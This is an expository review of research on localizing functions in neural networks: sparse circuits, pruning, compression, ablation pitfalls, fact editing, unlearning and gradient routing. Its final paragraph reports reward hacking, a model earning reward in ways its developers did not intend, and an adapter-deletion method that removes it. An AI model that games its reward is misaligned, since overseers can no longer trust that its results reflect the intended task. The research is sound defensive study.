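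The circuit for closing strings needs only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so they are fairly selective. A circuit that tracks how deeply lists are nested is less selective, because its six channels have 283 such connections. For more complex tasks, concepts were still spread across several components that also did other work.

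Gao and colleagues mainly measure circuit size by counting connections, which favours the sparse models. In a dense layer, 100 neurons that read from 100 channels have 10,000 connections, even if most of them hardly matter. A replication, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, counted components instead. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but on the third only some did, and by a smaller margin.

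The replication also found that the search can produce circuits that the model doesn't use. In a nonsense task, the model had to continue a sentence with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. A circuit of about 30 components did this with over 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing the right pronoun, needed fewer components, about 10, but a small circuit alone is weak evidence of where a function is.

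In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided this problem by testing single weights on ordinary text instead of searching for circuits. They removed one weight at a time and asked a language model to write a rule for where the removal changed the predictions. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. For a good rule, this had to recover at least three quarters of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else instead could recover at most a quarter.

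A short rule describing a weight held reliably on new text for 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model. In two models with the same architecture, such rules held for 9.6% of the weights in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Weight sparsity therefore makes individual weights more selective, though no short rule described most of the remaining weights.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable models. Widening the network without changing the number of nonzero weights improved both its predictions and its circuits, because each neuron then had fewer connections. Gao and colleagues kept the number of layers fixed in this comparison, as Korznikov and colleagues did throughout, so neither study tests the effect of depth.

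### Do dense models contain the same circuits?

If dense models use the same circuits in a less readable form, a sparse model could serve as a guide to a dense one that needs less compute. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model together with *bridges*, small maps that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. They changed the sparse model's channel that distinguishes single from double quotation marks and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

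This shows that the dense model has a direction for the kind of quotation mark, but not that a few of its components carry it, since a bridge can translate one sparse channel into a change in every coordinate of the dense model. The two kinds of model may also use the same algorithm but spread it over different numbers of components, as the networks that did modular addition with different numbers of neurons did. The nesting circuit averages a signal over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute it and cause mistakes. It did, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistakes.

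Dense models may also be less distributed than the sixteenfold difference implies, because some of that difference may come from counting channels of the residual stream as components. Gao and colleagues include these channels in their circuits, although no nonlinearity favours the residual stream's axes. Arora and colleagues found that, in ordinary language models, a computation can be described about as sparsely with MLP neurons as with the directions of a sparse autoencoder.

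## What does removing components show, and when does it mislead?

If a few neurons perform a skill and do little else, keeping only those neurons should preserve the skill, and removing only them should eliminate it without harming other skills. Pruning can test both predictions. An experimenter chooses one skill to keep and another to eliminate, ranks components by how much the first skill needs them, and removes the least useful first while measuring both skills. If the unwanted skill disappears long before the wanted one suffers, the two probably depend on different components.

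### Two skills in one small network

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, in *On the creation of narrow AI*, ran this test on a task whose structure they controlled. The task extends multitask sparse parity, in which one control bit selects a subtask. In the compositional version, several control bits can be on at once, and the network must output whether the selected subtasks' bits together contain an odd or even number of ones. If three subtasks have the answers odd, odd and even, the combined answer is even. A network that can already do the simple subtasks therefore only has to combine their answers.

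Networks do seem to learn a combined task by building on its simpler subtasks. With four subtasks of four bits each, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined task within two billion samples when the training data also included the simple subtasks, compared with none of 40 when it didn't. The combined skill probably reuses the components of the simple ones, so removing a component of a simple skill should harm both that skill and the combined one.

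For the pruning test, they used six subtasks of three bits each, in two families. One family contained subtasks 0, 1 and 2 and their combination, and the other contained subtasks 3, 4 and 5 and theirs. No input mixed the families, so a network could have given each family its own neurons. The goal was to keep the combined skill of one family (call it A) and lose that of the other (B). They scored each neuron $g$ by

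$$s_g=\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[L(\theta)-L(\theta_{\setminus g})\big]\Big|,$$

the change in the average loss on skill A when they removed the neuron, and then pruned from the lowest score to the highest. The absolute value comes after the average, so a neuron that helps on some inputs and does equal harm on others scores zero.

Accuracy on skill A usually fell quickly as neurons were pruned. But after 1,000 more training steps on A, the networks performed well again, even with many neurons gone. This training was too short to learn A from scratch, so part of the mechanism must have survived the pruning. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark then pruned as far as they could while still restoring A to 98% accuracy, and tried to restore B in the remaining network. They often partly succeeded, because the neurons kept for A had also retained some of B. Some neurons also had high scores for subtasks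 in both families.

The overlap between the skills depended strongly on the random seed. The experiment used networks of five widths, with five seeds for each width. In some networks, pruning for skill A removed skill B permanently, while in others B came back. The data and the training rule were the same, so chance in the starting weights or the order of samples can decide whether two skills separate. One trained network is therefore weak evidence about what a task or architecture generally produces.

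### A penalty on whole neurons

The same study then trained the networks further on skill A alone, with a penalty called the *group lasso*:

$$R(\theta)=\sum_g\sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}\theta_i^2}.$$

Each group $g$ contains one neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights. The penalty is the sum of the groups' L2 norms, so it acts like an L1 penalty on whole neurons.

A penalty that sums the norms of each neuron's weights concentrates a function because the total grows with the number of neurons sharing the function. If one unit of effect is divided equally among $k$ neurons, each with one incoming and one outgoing weight of equal size, every weight has size $1/\sqrt k$. Each neuron then adds $\sqrt{2/k}$ to the penalty, for a total of $\sqrt{2k}$, which is 1.4 for one neuron, 4.5 for ten and 10 for fifty. Ordinary weight decay gives the same penalty in all three cases.

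After 10,000 steps with the group lasso, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark could remove more neurons without losing skill A, but they could not restore skill B at any level of pruning. This shows that the penalty can make a network easy to narrow down to one skill, but not that it sorts two skills into separate neurons. The extra training contained only A and didn't reward keeping B, so the penalty could shrink B's weights wherever they were. The five-rule networks under an L1 penalty were a harder case because they had to keep all five rules.

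### Removing everything but Python

Results from larger networks are harder to interpret. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark tried to reduce a handwritten-digit classifier with two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons to only its ability to recognize even digits. Pruning was the only method that consistently reached 97% accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. The skill can therefore fit in very few neurons, but the test does not show whether those neurons served only even digits in the original network.

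They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to keep its ability to predict Python code. Removing every neuron in turn would have taken too much computation, so they estimated the effect of each removal from the gradient:

$$\hat s_g=\Big|\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}\cdot(\theta_{\setminus g}-\theta)\Big|.$$

Pruning the lowest-scoring MLP neurons raised the loss quickly, even when few were removed. Further training on Python reversed the increase. The group lasso made the loss rise more slowly with pruning but slightly worsened the model's predictions, and pruning without it and then retraining was more efficient overall.

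In one comparison, they removed half of the neurons and a fifth of the residual stream's dimensions, choosing them either by score or at random. The model pruned by score returned to its original loss of about 1.3 after 5,365 training steps, when the randomly pruned model had a loss of 1.301. They take this as a sign that the model has no distinct set of Python neurons, or at least none that their scores identify.

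Two features of the experiment weaken that conclusion. First, thousands of steps of retraining can rebuild a skill in whatever neurons remain, and the model pruned by score did better than the randomly pruned one before retraining. Second, the scores were inaccurate for some of the components removed. On a logarithmic scale, their correlation with the true effects was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for dimensions of the residual stream, so choosing dimensions by score was close to choosing them at random. The study also didn't measure how pruning affected the model's other abilities, so it can't show whether pruning separated Python from them.

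### What compression loses first

Engineers usually prune networks to save memory and computing time, but the results also show which abilities fail first. In an influential early study, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 image classifiers at each level of pruning and compared the most common answer of the pruned networks with that of the unpruned ones. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, pruning 90% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%, but it changed the most common answer on 5,136 test images, about a tenth of the total. They concluded that compression mainly harms performance on unusual cases.

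Many of the affected images were ambiguous as well as unusual. When 85 people examined a sample, 59% of the affected images showed several objects, compared with 40% of the others, and 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9%. The unpruned networks classified only 40% of the affected images correctly. Small changes to a network can change its answer on such images. Storing the weights as 16-bit numbers removed no weights and lowered accuracy by 0.03 percentage points. But it changed the most common answer on 2,019 images, more than the 1,819 changed by removing 30% of the weights.

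Tropeano and Ruotsalo (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, repeated the analysis on text. The damage was again concentrated in a particular subset of examples, but regardless of how frequent their class was. This subset contained many of the examples that most influence how well the model generalizes.

Removing parts of a language model can damage its recall of facts before its more general skills. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) found in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* that cutting a model's size by more than 30% substantially reduced its recall of facts from training, while its ability to use information in the prompt largely survived cuts of 60% to 70%. Merullo and colleagues found a similar order when they removed directions of low curvature. The damage can be narrow. In one of their examples, the edited model reproduced every step of the original's reasoning on an arithmetic problem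 but added 20, 80 and 160 incorrectly, getting 220 instead of 260.

Jin and colleagues also found that fact recall declines before prompt reading in smaller models trained from scratch, with nothing removed. So the same order after removal doesn't show that facts have their own fragile weights. Recalling many facts may need more capacity than reading a prompt does, wherever a large model stores them.

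### Rare facts can outlast common ones

If pruning removed the least used knowledge first, rare facts should disappear before common ones. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, found the opposite on PopQA, a set of factual questions grouped by popularity. They compressed three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with 11 methods, some of which prune and some of which store weights less precisely. For each group of facts $g$, they calculated the share of accuracy that survived,

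$$r_g=\frac{\text{accuracy after compression}}{\text{accuracy before}}.$$

After pruning, the models still answered questions about popular facts most accurately, but in almost every case they kept a larger share of their original accuracy on rare facts. With about 5% of its layers removed, one model lost 19% of the rare facts it had known and 38% to 40% of the others. When pruning kept a fixed number of weights in every small block, the share of accuracy that survived was 23 to 40 percentage points higher for rare facts than the average for all facts.

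Guessing could explain some of this. Suppose a model can guess the answers to 10% of the questions in each group from general patterns, for example by inferring a person's nationality from their name. It also remembers the answers to another 35% of the popular questions and 5% of the rare ones. If compression destroys half of the memories in both groups but doesn't affect guessing, accuracy falls from 45% to 27.5% on popular questions and from 15% to 12.5% on rare ones. The model keeps 61% of its accuracy on popular questions and 83% on rare ones, although it loses the same share of its memories in each group. Wu and colleagues did not separate guesses from memories. On a second dataset, Head-to-Tail, the order was less consistent.

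These results don't directly contradict those of Merullo and colleagues. Their edit hurt rare facts most, but it targeted directions that few inputs use. Ordinary compression doesn't target those directions, so there is less reason to expect it to spare common facts.

A wrong answer after pruning also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) took questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly both in its own words and as multiple choice, then removed half of the model's weights with WANDA, a method that prunes without retraining. On 39% of the Swahili questions and 12% of the English ones, the pruned model no longer produced the right answer but still chose it from a list of four.

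In these cases, the first token of the right answer had typically dropped from first to third or fourth in the model's ranking of about 152,000 tokens. When the model always chose the most likely token, pruning reduced its accuracy on questions in nine languages from 46.9% to 37.8%. But the share of questions with a correct answer among ten random samples hardly changed, from 57.0% to 56.3%. Adding one worked example to the prompt reduced the loss in Swahili from 23.5 percentage points to 5.5. Smaller Qwen models more often lost the ability to choose the right answer too, so some pruning does destroy knowledge. An experimenter has to try to restore the skill to tell whether pruning destroyed it or only made the model less likely to use it.

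### When either of two neurons is enough

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a component does nothing because its removal changes nothing. Suppose two neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$, both output 1 on French text and 0 on anything else. If the next step computes $\min(1,h_1+h_2)$, either neuron is enough. If it computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-1)$, the network needs both. On French text, removal gives these outputs:

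| Neurons removed | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| $h_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| $h_2$ | 1 | 0 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 0 | 0 |

When either is enough, both neurons score zero alone, although together they perform the whole function. When the network needs both, each seems to perform all of it. Write $\Delta$ for the fall in output after a removal. Then the quantity

$$\Delta_{12}-\Delta_1-\Delta_2$$

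is $+1$ in the redundant case and $-1$ in the other. Single removals can't supply $\Delta_{12}$, and a layer of 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs to test, before considering larger groups.

Redundancy can also make pruning misleading. If an experimenter scores every neuron only once, in the intact network, $h_1$ and $h_2$ both rank at the bottom. Pruning then removes both and destroys a function that needed only one of them. Scoring again after each removal would avoid this, because $h_2$ scores 1 once $h_1$ is gone. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark ranked their neurons in a single pass, so some of the rapid decline in the parity networks may come from redundancy instead of overlap between skills. They acknowledge that a better pruning strategy might have separated the skills more successfully.

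### Searching for memorized text

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) used two tests to measure how much the choice of localization method matters. In the first, they trained the model to memorize a sentence about something it had never seen, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, by changing the outgoing weights of a random 1% of its neurons. Each method then had to find those neurons. In the second, each method chose neurons for a passage the model had memorized in its original training. They removed those neurons and measured how accurately the model predicted the next tokens of that passage and of other memorized ones.

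The results for Pythia-2.8B differ widely. The middle column gives the share of the changed neurons that each method found when it could select 1% of the neurons in each layer. The last two columns give the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, after 0.5% of the neurons in nearly every layer were removed.

| Method | Changed neurons found | Fall on the chosen passage | Fall on other passages |
|---|---|---|---|
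| Hard Concrete: learn an on–off mask for all neurons together | 34% | 53 | 10.5 |
| Slimming: learn a graded mask for all neurons together | 37% | 45 | 7.0 |
| Integrated gradients: add up gradients as activations rise from zero | 12% | 30 | 2.1 |
| Remove one neuron at a time | 11% | 26 | 2.5 |
| Activity times size of outgoing weights | 8% | 26 | 6.1 |
| Random choice | 1% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Every method did much better than chance, and the two tests ranked them similarly. Removing one neuron at a time measures each neuron's individual effect exactly, but it found less than a third as many of the changed neurons as the methods that learn a mask for all neurons together. We would expect this if neurons compensate for each other's removal or work in combination. Some of the changed neurons may also contribute little to the memory, so even a perfect method might not find all of them.

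The methods that erased a passage best also did the most damage to other passages. Removing the neurons for one postal address made the model forget other addresses, with similar confusion among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. These tests can't show whether the methods are imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related texts.

Chang and colleagues also removed the same number of neurons from GPT2-XL in two ways, either across 47 layers or from a single layer. Removing them across 47 layers erased more of the chosen passage than removing them from any single layer except layer 1, and the layer 1 removals also badly damaged other memorized passages. Memorized text therefore seems to be distributed over many layers.

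Weights that matter for one collection of texts may not matter for another. Merullo and colleagues tested BalancedSubnet, a method that learns from examples of memorized text which individual weights to remove. It reduced verbatim recitation to 6% on passages from the training data, but only to 60% on historical quotations, where the test was easier. Their own edit, which doesn't rely on examples of memorized text to choose directions, reduced recitation of the same quotations much further.

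### Backups that respond to damage

In the two-neuron example, both neurons are always active, but language models also contain components that change their output when another component is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after one attention layer is ablated, another often compensates. It also reports that late MLP layers tend to reduce the score of the most likely token. If an ablation lowers that token's score, these layers may reduce it less, which would hide part of the damage.

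Training with dropout could encourage such backups, but the effect also occurred in models trained without it.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect for single attention heads. Suppose a head directly adds $d$ to the score of the correct token. If nothing else changed, replacing the head's output with its output on an unrelated input should lower the score by about $d$. Any smaller fall is self-repair:

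$$\text{self-repair}=d-\text{actual fall in the score}.$$

For example, if $d=1$ and the score falls by only 0.3, the rest of the model has made up for 0.7. The study measured heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens and averaged each head's results over the 2% of tokens where its direct contribution was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete.

Even heads in the last layer showed this effect, although no attention or MLP layer follows them. The final normalization step, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size, can produce it without any backup. Suppose the residual stream has 8 units in the direction of the correct token, 4 of them from the head, and 6 units at right angles to it. Its length is 10, so the score after normalization is 0.8. Removing the head leaves 4 units in the correct direction and reduces the length to 7.2. Dividing by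 this shorter length gives a score of 0.55, whereas dividing by the old length would give 0.4, so normalization makes up for more than a third of the loss.

An ablation score measures the damaged network after these adjustments, so it can understate what a component normally contributes. The direct contribution $d$ avoids this problem but leaves out the head's effects through later layers.

### Finding a fact and changing it

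*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the best place to edit a fact is the place where a method called *causal tracing* locates it. In causal tracing, the experimenter adds noise to the name of a subject until the model can no longer recall a fact about it. In the paper's example, adding noise to "Space Needle" lowers the probability of "Seattle" as its location from 0.923 to 0.001. The experimenter then restores the original activity at one token position in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns. A large recovery means that those layers carry information about the fact.

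Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers. They then used ROME, which rewrites a fact by changing one MLP weight matrix, to insert false answers at different layers. The tracing results were almost useless for predicting where the edits would work. In layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to rewrite, with a correlation of −0.13. In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

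These percentages need careful interpretation because ROME's average score was above 96% of the maximum in every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation in scores therefore probably reflects how badly edits to the last layer worked, which left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues report the same conclusion with other editing methods, models and measures of success. When they changed the editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, tracing results and editing success were related, but it was still better to ignore the tracing and edit an early or middle layer.

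An edit can work far from where the original fact is stored, perhaps because every layer adds to the same sum, the residual stream. If the stored fact raises the score of "Seattle" by 3, another layer can override it by raising the score of "Paris" by more, so the old fact may still be in the weights after the edit.

Erasing knowledge is a stricter test than overriding it, and targeting the right location may help with erasure. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters that had memorized the personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let training on each group's details change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then tried to remove the details of three groups with several unlearning methods, and checked whether the methods had mainly changed the weights assigned to those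 groups.

The score was the probability that a randomly chosen assigned weight showed a larger or more telling change than a randomly chosen other weight, so guessing gives 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best ordinary method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, although it suppressed the addresses almost completely. A method that was given the true locations scored 0.915, which is unsurprising because it could change only the assigned weights. Those weights were scattered at random, which may make them much harder to find than a location that emerged from unconstrained training.

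Testing what the models could relearn gives better evidence. Boglioni and colleagues trained them briefly on other people's details, then prompted them 200 times for each erased email address. The model edited at the true locations leaked the fewest addresses. But for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted this attack equally well without targeting the right weights.

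## Can training be made to put a function in a chosen place?

Boglioni and colleagues chose which weights would store details about their invented people by setting the gradients of all other weights to zero whenever a model trained on those details. The models scored about as well on general tests as models trained without the restriction. A network can apparently store facts in an arbitrary set of weights if training on those facts updates only that set.

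### Gradient routing

This way of training is called gradient routing, and Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced it as a general method in *Gradient Routing*. The developer reserves part of the network, such as a few neurons in each layer, and labels some of the training data that teaches the target function. On a labelled example, the whole network still computes the prediction, but the error updates only the reserved part. Other examples update the network as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero, which should remove the function.

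In ordinary training, the gradient at a value $v$ inside the network is a sum over the later values $u$ that depend on it. Gradient routing multiplies each term by a number $\alpha$, which the developer chooses for each training example:

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_u \alpha_{vu}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}.$$

With $\alpha=1$ everywhere, this is ordinary training, and $\alpha=0$ blocks learning along that connection.

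Cloud and colleagues tested the method on a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into a 32-number code and rebuilds the images from it. During training, images of 0 to 4 could update the network only through one half of the code, and images of 5 to 9 only through the other. An L1 penalty kept the code sparse. They then trained a new decoder on the half reserved for 5 to 9. It rebuilt those digits but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. A network trained on only one set of digits can usually encode the other set too, so this split does not happen automatically.

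Routing can also give a feature its own coordinate in the residual stream, where little in ordinary training pushes features to line up with the axes. In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues restricted learning from one token, "California", to a single coordinate in 13 layers. The tokens whose output directions lined up best with that coordinate included "California" and some they had not routed, such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

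### Absorption

Routing some examples of a function also draws what the network learns from similar, unlabelled examples into the reserved part, an effect Cloud and colleagues call *absorption*. They tested it on a model with 28 million parameters trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees, forests or woodland. When they labelled only some of these stories, routing them and then deleting the reserved part made the model worse at predicting such stories than leaving the labelled ones out of training did. It also made the model worse at predicting other stories, and this damage grew as they routed more data.

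They suggest that labelled examples first build useful features in the reserved part. These features are also active on similar unlabelled examples, where they reduce the prediction error, so the rest of the network has less to learn.

A small calculation illustrates the idea. Suppose a function needs a total contribution of 1, of which the reserved part supplies $r$ and the general part $g$. The remaining error is $e=1-r-g$. All examples of the function update the reserved part, but only the unlabelled share $u$ updates the general part. If each part has a single weight, then

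$$\frac{dr}{dt}=e,\qquad \frac{dg}{dt}=u\,e,\qquad\text{so}\qquad g=\frac{u}{1+u}$$

at the end of training. With half of the examples unlabelled, the general part supplies a third of the function. If the developer had instead discarded the labelled half, the general part would eventually have learned the whole function from the other half.

The effect is stronger if each part has two weights in series, one into a neuron and one out of it. Each contribution then grows in proportion to its current size, which gives $g/g_0=(r/r_0)^u$, where $r_0$ and $g_0$ are the starting values. If both start at 0.01 and half of the examples are unlabelled, the general part ends up supplying only about 0.10, because the reserved part grows faster from the start and takes a growing share of each update. In a real network the general part is much larger and could learn faster, so the calculation explains the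 direction of the effect but not its size.

Absorption requires the reserved part to be active on unlabelled examples. Cloud and colleagues found no absorption in DEMix, an architecture with a separate expert for each kind of data. Its reserved expert is not used to predict unlabelled stories, so the other expert has to learn from them in full.

Deleting the reserved part can also harm unrelated abilities. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general educational text. The increase was larger on virology text only after brief further training on general text and then on two virology examples, when the remaining increases were 0.18 on virology text and 0.03 on general text. The model had therefore used the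 neurons for general text as well, though the later difference suggests that they held some of the virology knowledge.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. The original method blocks gradients at a neuron's activation, which also changes the gradients reaching earlier layers. It doesn't protect the neuron's outgoing weights, because their gradient depends only on the activation and on the gradient at the layer's output. The new version computes all gradients normally and then sets those of the protected weights to zero. It divides the training data into three classes:

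| Training data | Parts that compute the prediction | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target | Whole network | Reserved part only |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | Whole network |
| Labelled as something else | General part only | General part only |

The last row addresses the problem in the virology test, since it trains the general part to work with the reserved part switched off.

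In one test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden MLP units in each layer. They labelled a quarter of the English text as English, left the rest unlabelled, and hid varying amounts of Spanish in the unlabelled data.

Whenever some Spanish was unlabelled, masking and deletion left the model worse at Spanish than data filtering or the original form of gradient routing did. The masked model was better at English than a model trained with the original form of gradient routing, but somewhat worse than one trained on filtered data. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, it was about as good at English as the model trained on filtered data was after 80% of its training.

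Shilov and colleagues measured how much Spanish escaped into the general part by finding how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss:

$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in the masked run}}.$$

Leakage is 1 by definition for data filtering. In one masked run, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but ended up only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was 0.007 (965,000 divided by 144 million). In the model with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled.

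Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. The larger models also trained on more data, so the drop could be due to size, data or both. Leakage is also measured in tokens rather than ability. A model learns most from the first tokens of a new language, so a model with 1% leakage can keep much more than 1% of its ability in Spanish.

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly by measuring the size of each part's gradients relative to its weights, with no masking. Spanish text mainly updated the reserved part, and English text mainly updated the general part. But within the general part, the two languages produced updates of similar size. They suggest the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. They took these measurements in a model trained with perfect labels, so the results don't show how absorption develops when labels are missing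 from the start.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

A harder test used a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. The target was biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier and were naturally imperfect, since an article outside biology may still contain some biology. In each layer, 1 of 32 heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units were reserved for biology.

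Shilov and colleagues compared masking with two filters. The weak filter left out biology articles, while the strict one also left out medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They converted each loss into a compute penalty, which is how much less training an ordinary model would need to perform equally well:

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | About 95% | 7% | −10% |
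| Strict filter | About 95% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | About 6% |

The filtered models beat the ordinary one on general topics because they used the same number of training steps on a narrower range of text. Masking removed the most biology knowledge and preserved more knowledge of related subjects than the strict filter, but on general topics it lost the equivalent of about 6% of the training compute.

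These penalties were measured after deletion, but the masked model already had an 85% penalty on biology before deletion. Much of the apparent removal therefore comes from the model never having learned biology well, probably because the reserved part was too small or the masking too strict. A looser version gives better evidence that training can put knowledge in a chosen place. It had 256 reserved units per layer, and biology text could also update the embeddings and the MLP layers' output weights. Its biology penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% afterwards, with little harm to other subjects.

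Shilov and colleagues also measured how quickly the models could relearn biology. After masking and deletion, the model needed 92 million biology tokens to match an ordinary model, the same as after strict filtering. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million. A model treated with RMU, a fine-tuning method that disrupts a model's internal representation of a subject, needed only 13 million. The masked model's slower relearning may be partly due to its slightly poorer general ability. It took about as long to recover as a weakly filtered model of similar general ability, and it improved faster at first.

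### When forced localization fails

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about gradient masking. They trained a language model on 20,000 children's stories shown once and 100 stories repeated 128 times. To try to confine memorized text to a reserved set of MLP neurons, they updated only those neurons on the repeated stories and only the remaining MLP neurons on the other stories.

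The model learned more slowly than an ordinary one and predicted new stories worse, even with all its neurons in place. Deleting the reserved neurons made its predictions even worse, and this effect grew during training.

Ghosal and colleagues attribute the extra damage to *co-adaptation*. Blocking gradients doesn't stop the reserved neurons from contributing to predictions on other text. Suppose the correct output is 1 and the reserved neurons supply 0.2. Training then adjusts the general neurons to supply only 0.8, so deleting the reserved neurons leaves an error of 0.2. This can happen even if no example of the target function ever updated the general neurons. For a simplified linear network, Ghosal and colleagues prove that deletion does not recover the model that training without the memorized example would have produced.

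Differences in design could explain much of the disagreement with Shilov and colleagues. Selective gradient masking turns off the reserved part for some of the other text, which trains the general part to work alone. It also lets unlabelled data update the whole network, whereas the experiment with repeated stories had no MLP neurons that learned from all the data.

The choice of target also matters. Repeated stories teach the same English as the rest of the data and made up about 39% of the stories shown during training, so excluding the general neurons from them removed much of what those neurons could have learned. Spanish made up an even larger share of the bilingual data, but a model needs little of it to predict English. In ordinarily trained models, Ghosal and colleagues also found that memorized random strings were easier to remove without damage than memorized stories, which suggests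 similarity to other text makes separation harder. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

Ghosal and colleagues' alternative, memorization sinks, keeps a set of shared neurons active on every sequence, so all the data updates them. Each sequence also activates its own fixed subset of a separate pool of neurons, the sinks. Training on other sequences keeps overwriting what the shared neurons memorize, but it changes any given subset of sinks less often. Memorized text therefore tends to accumulate in the sinks, while the shared neurons retain what many sequences have in common.

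With the sinks switched off, the small model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary one. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, switching off the sinks reduced the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones by at least half. The shared neurons can still hold a good deal of memorized text.

Shilov and colleagues also tested a version of masking that they describe as closely resembling memorization sinks, and it separated biology less well than their own method. This wasn't a full test of memorization sinks, because it reserved one fixed set of neurons for the whole subject instead of selecting neurons for each sequence.

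### Larger models in 2026

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Each model had a shared core and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on these subjects always updated the matching module. In the main experiment, which used 800 million parameters, it also updated the core about half of the time. The researchers switched on a random module for some of the general text, so the core learned to work with or without one.

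The models closely matched ones trained on filtered data at every size, although Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion parameters and above. With complete labels, small adapters added to a finished model worked about as well, so routing helped mainly when labels were missing. With half of the data labelled, the model without the relevant modules performed on the removed subjects like an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. The figure for filtering was 85%. Some of the remaining ability comes from general text rather than leakage. Roland and colleagues attribute the difference between routing and filtering to absorption but did not test this directly.

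Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, extended memorization sinks to about six million Wikipedia articles. Each MLP layer of their billion-parameter model has 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others, of which each article uses 100. Two articles share about one of these neurons on average, but each neuron serves about 75,000 articles. An article's facts are therefore localized in a particular combination of neurons rather than in any single neuron.

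When Ghosal and colleagues replaced an article's combination with that of the most similar article, the model lost most facts found only in the original article but kept facts that also appeared elsewhere, much like a model retrained without the article. This approach works better than dividing the network into millions of separate modules, but retrieving an article's facts requires identifying its combination each time.

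The largest experiments so far route behaviour instead of knowledge. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, studied *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers did not intend. They added two small adapters to a trained model and let examples flagged by a monitor update only one of them. In an 8-billion-parameter model, deleting that adapter reduced reward hacking to nearly zero. When both adapters learned from every example, deleting one left the rate at about 22%.

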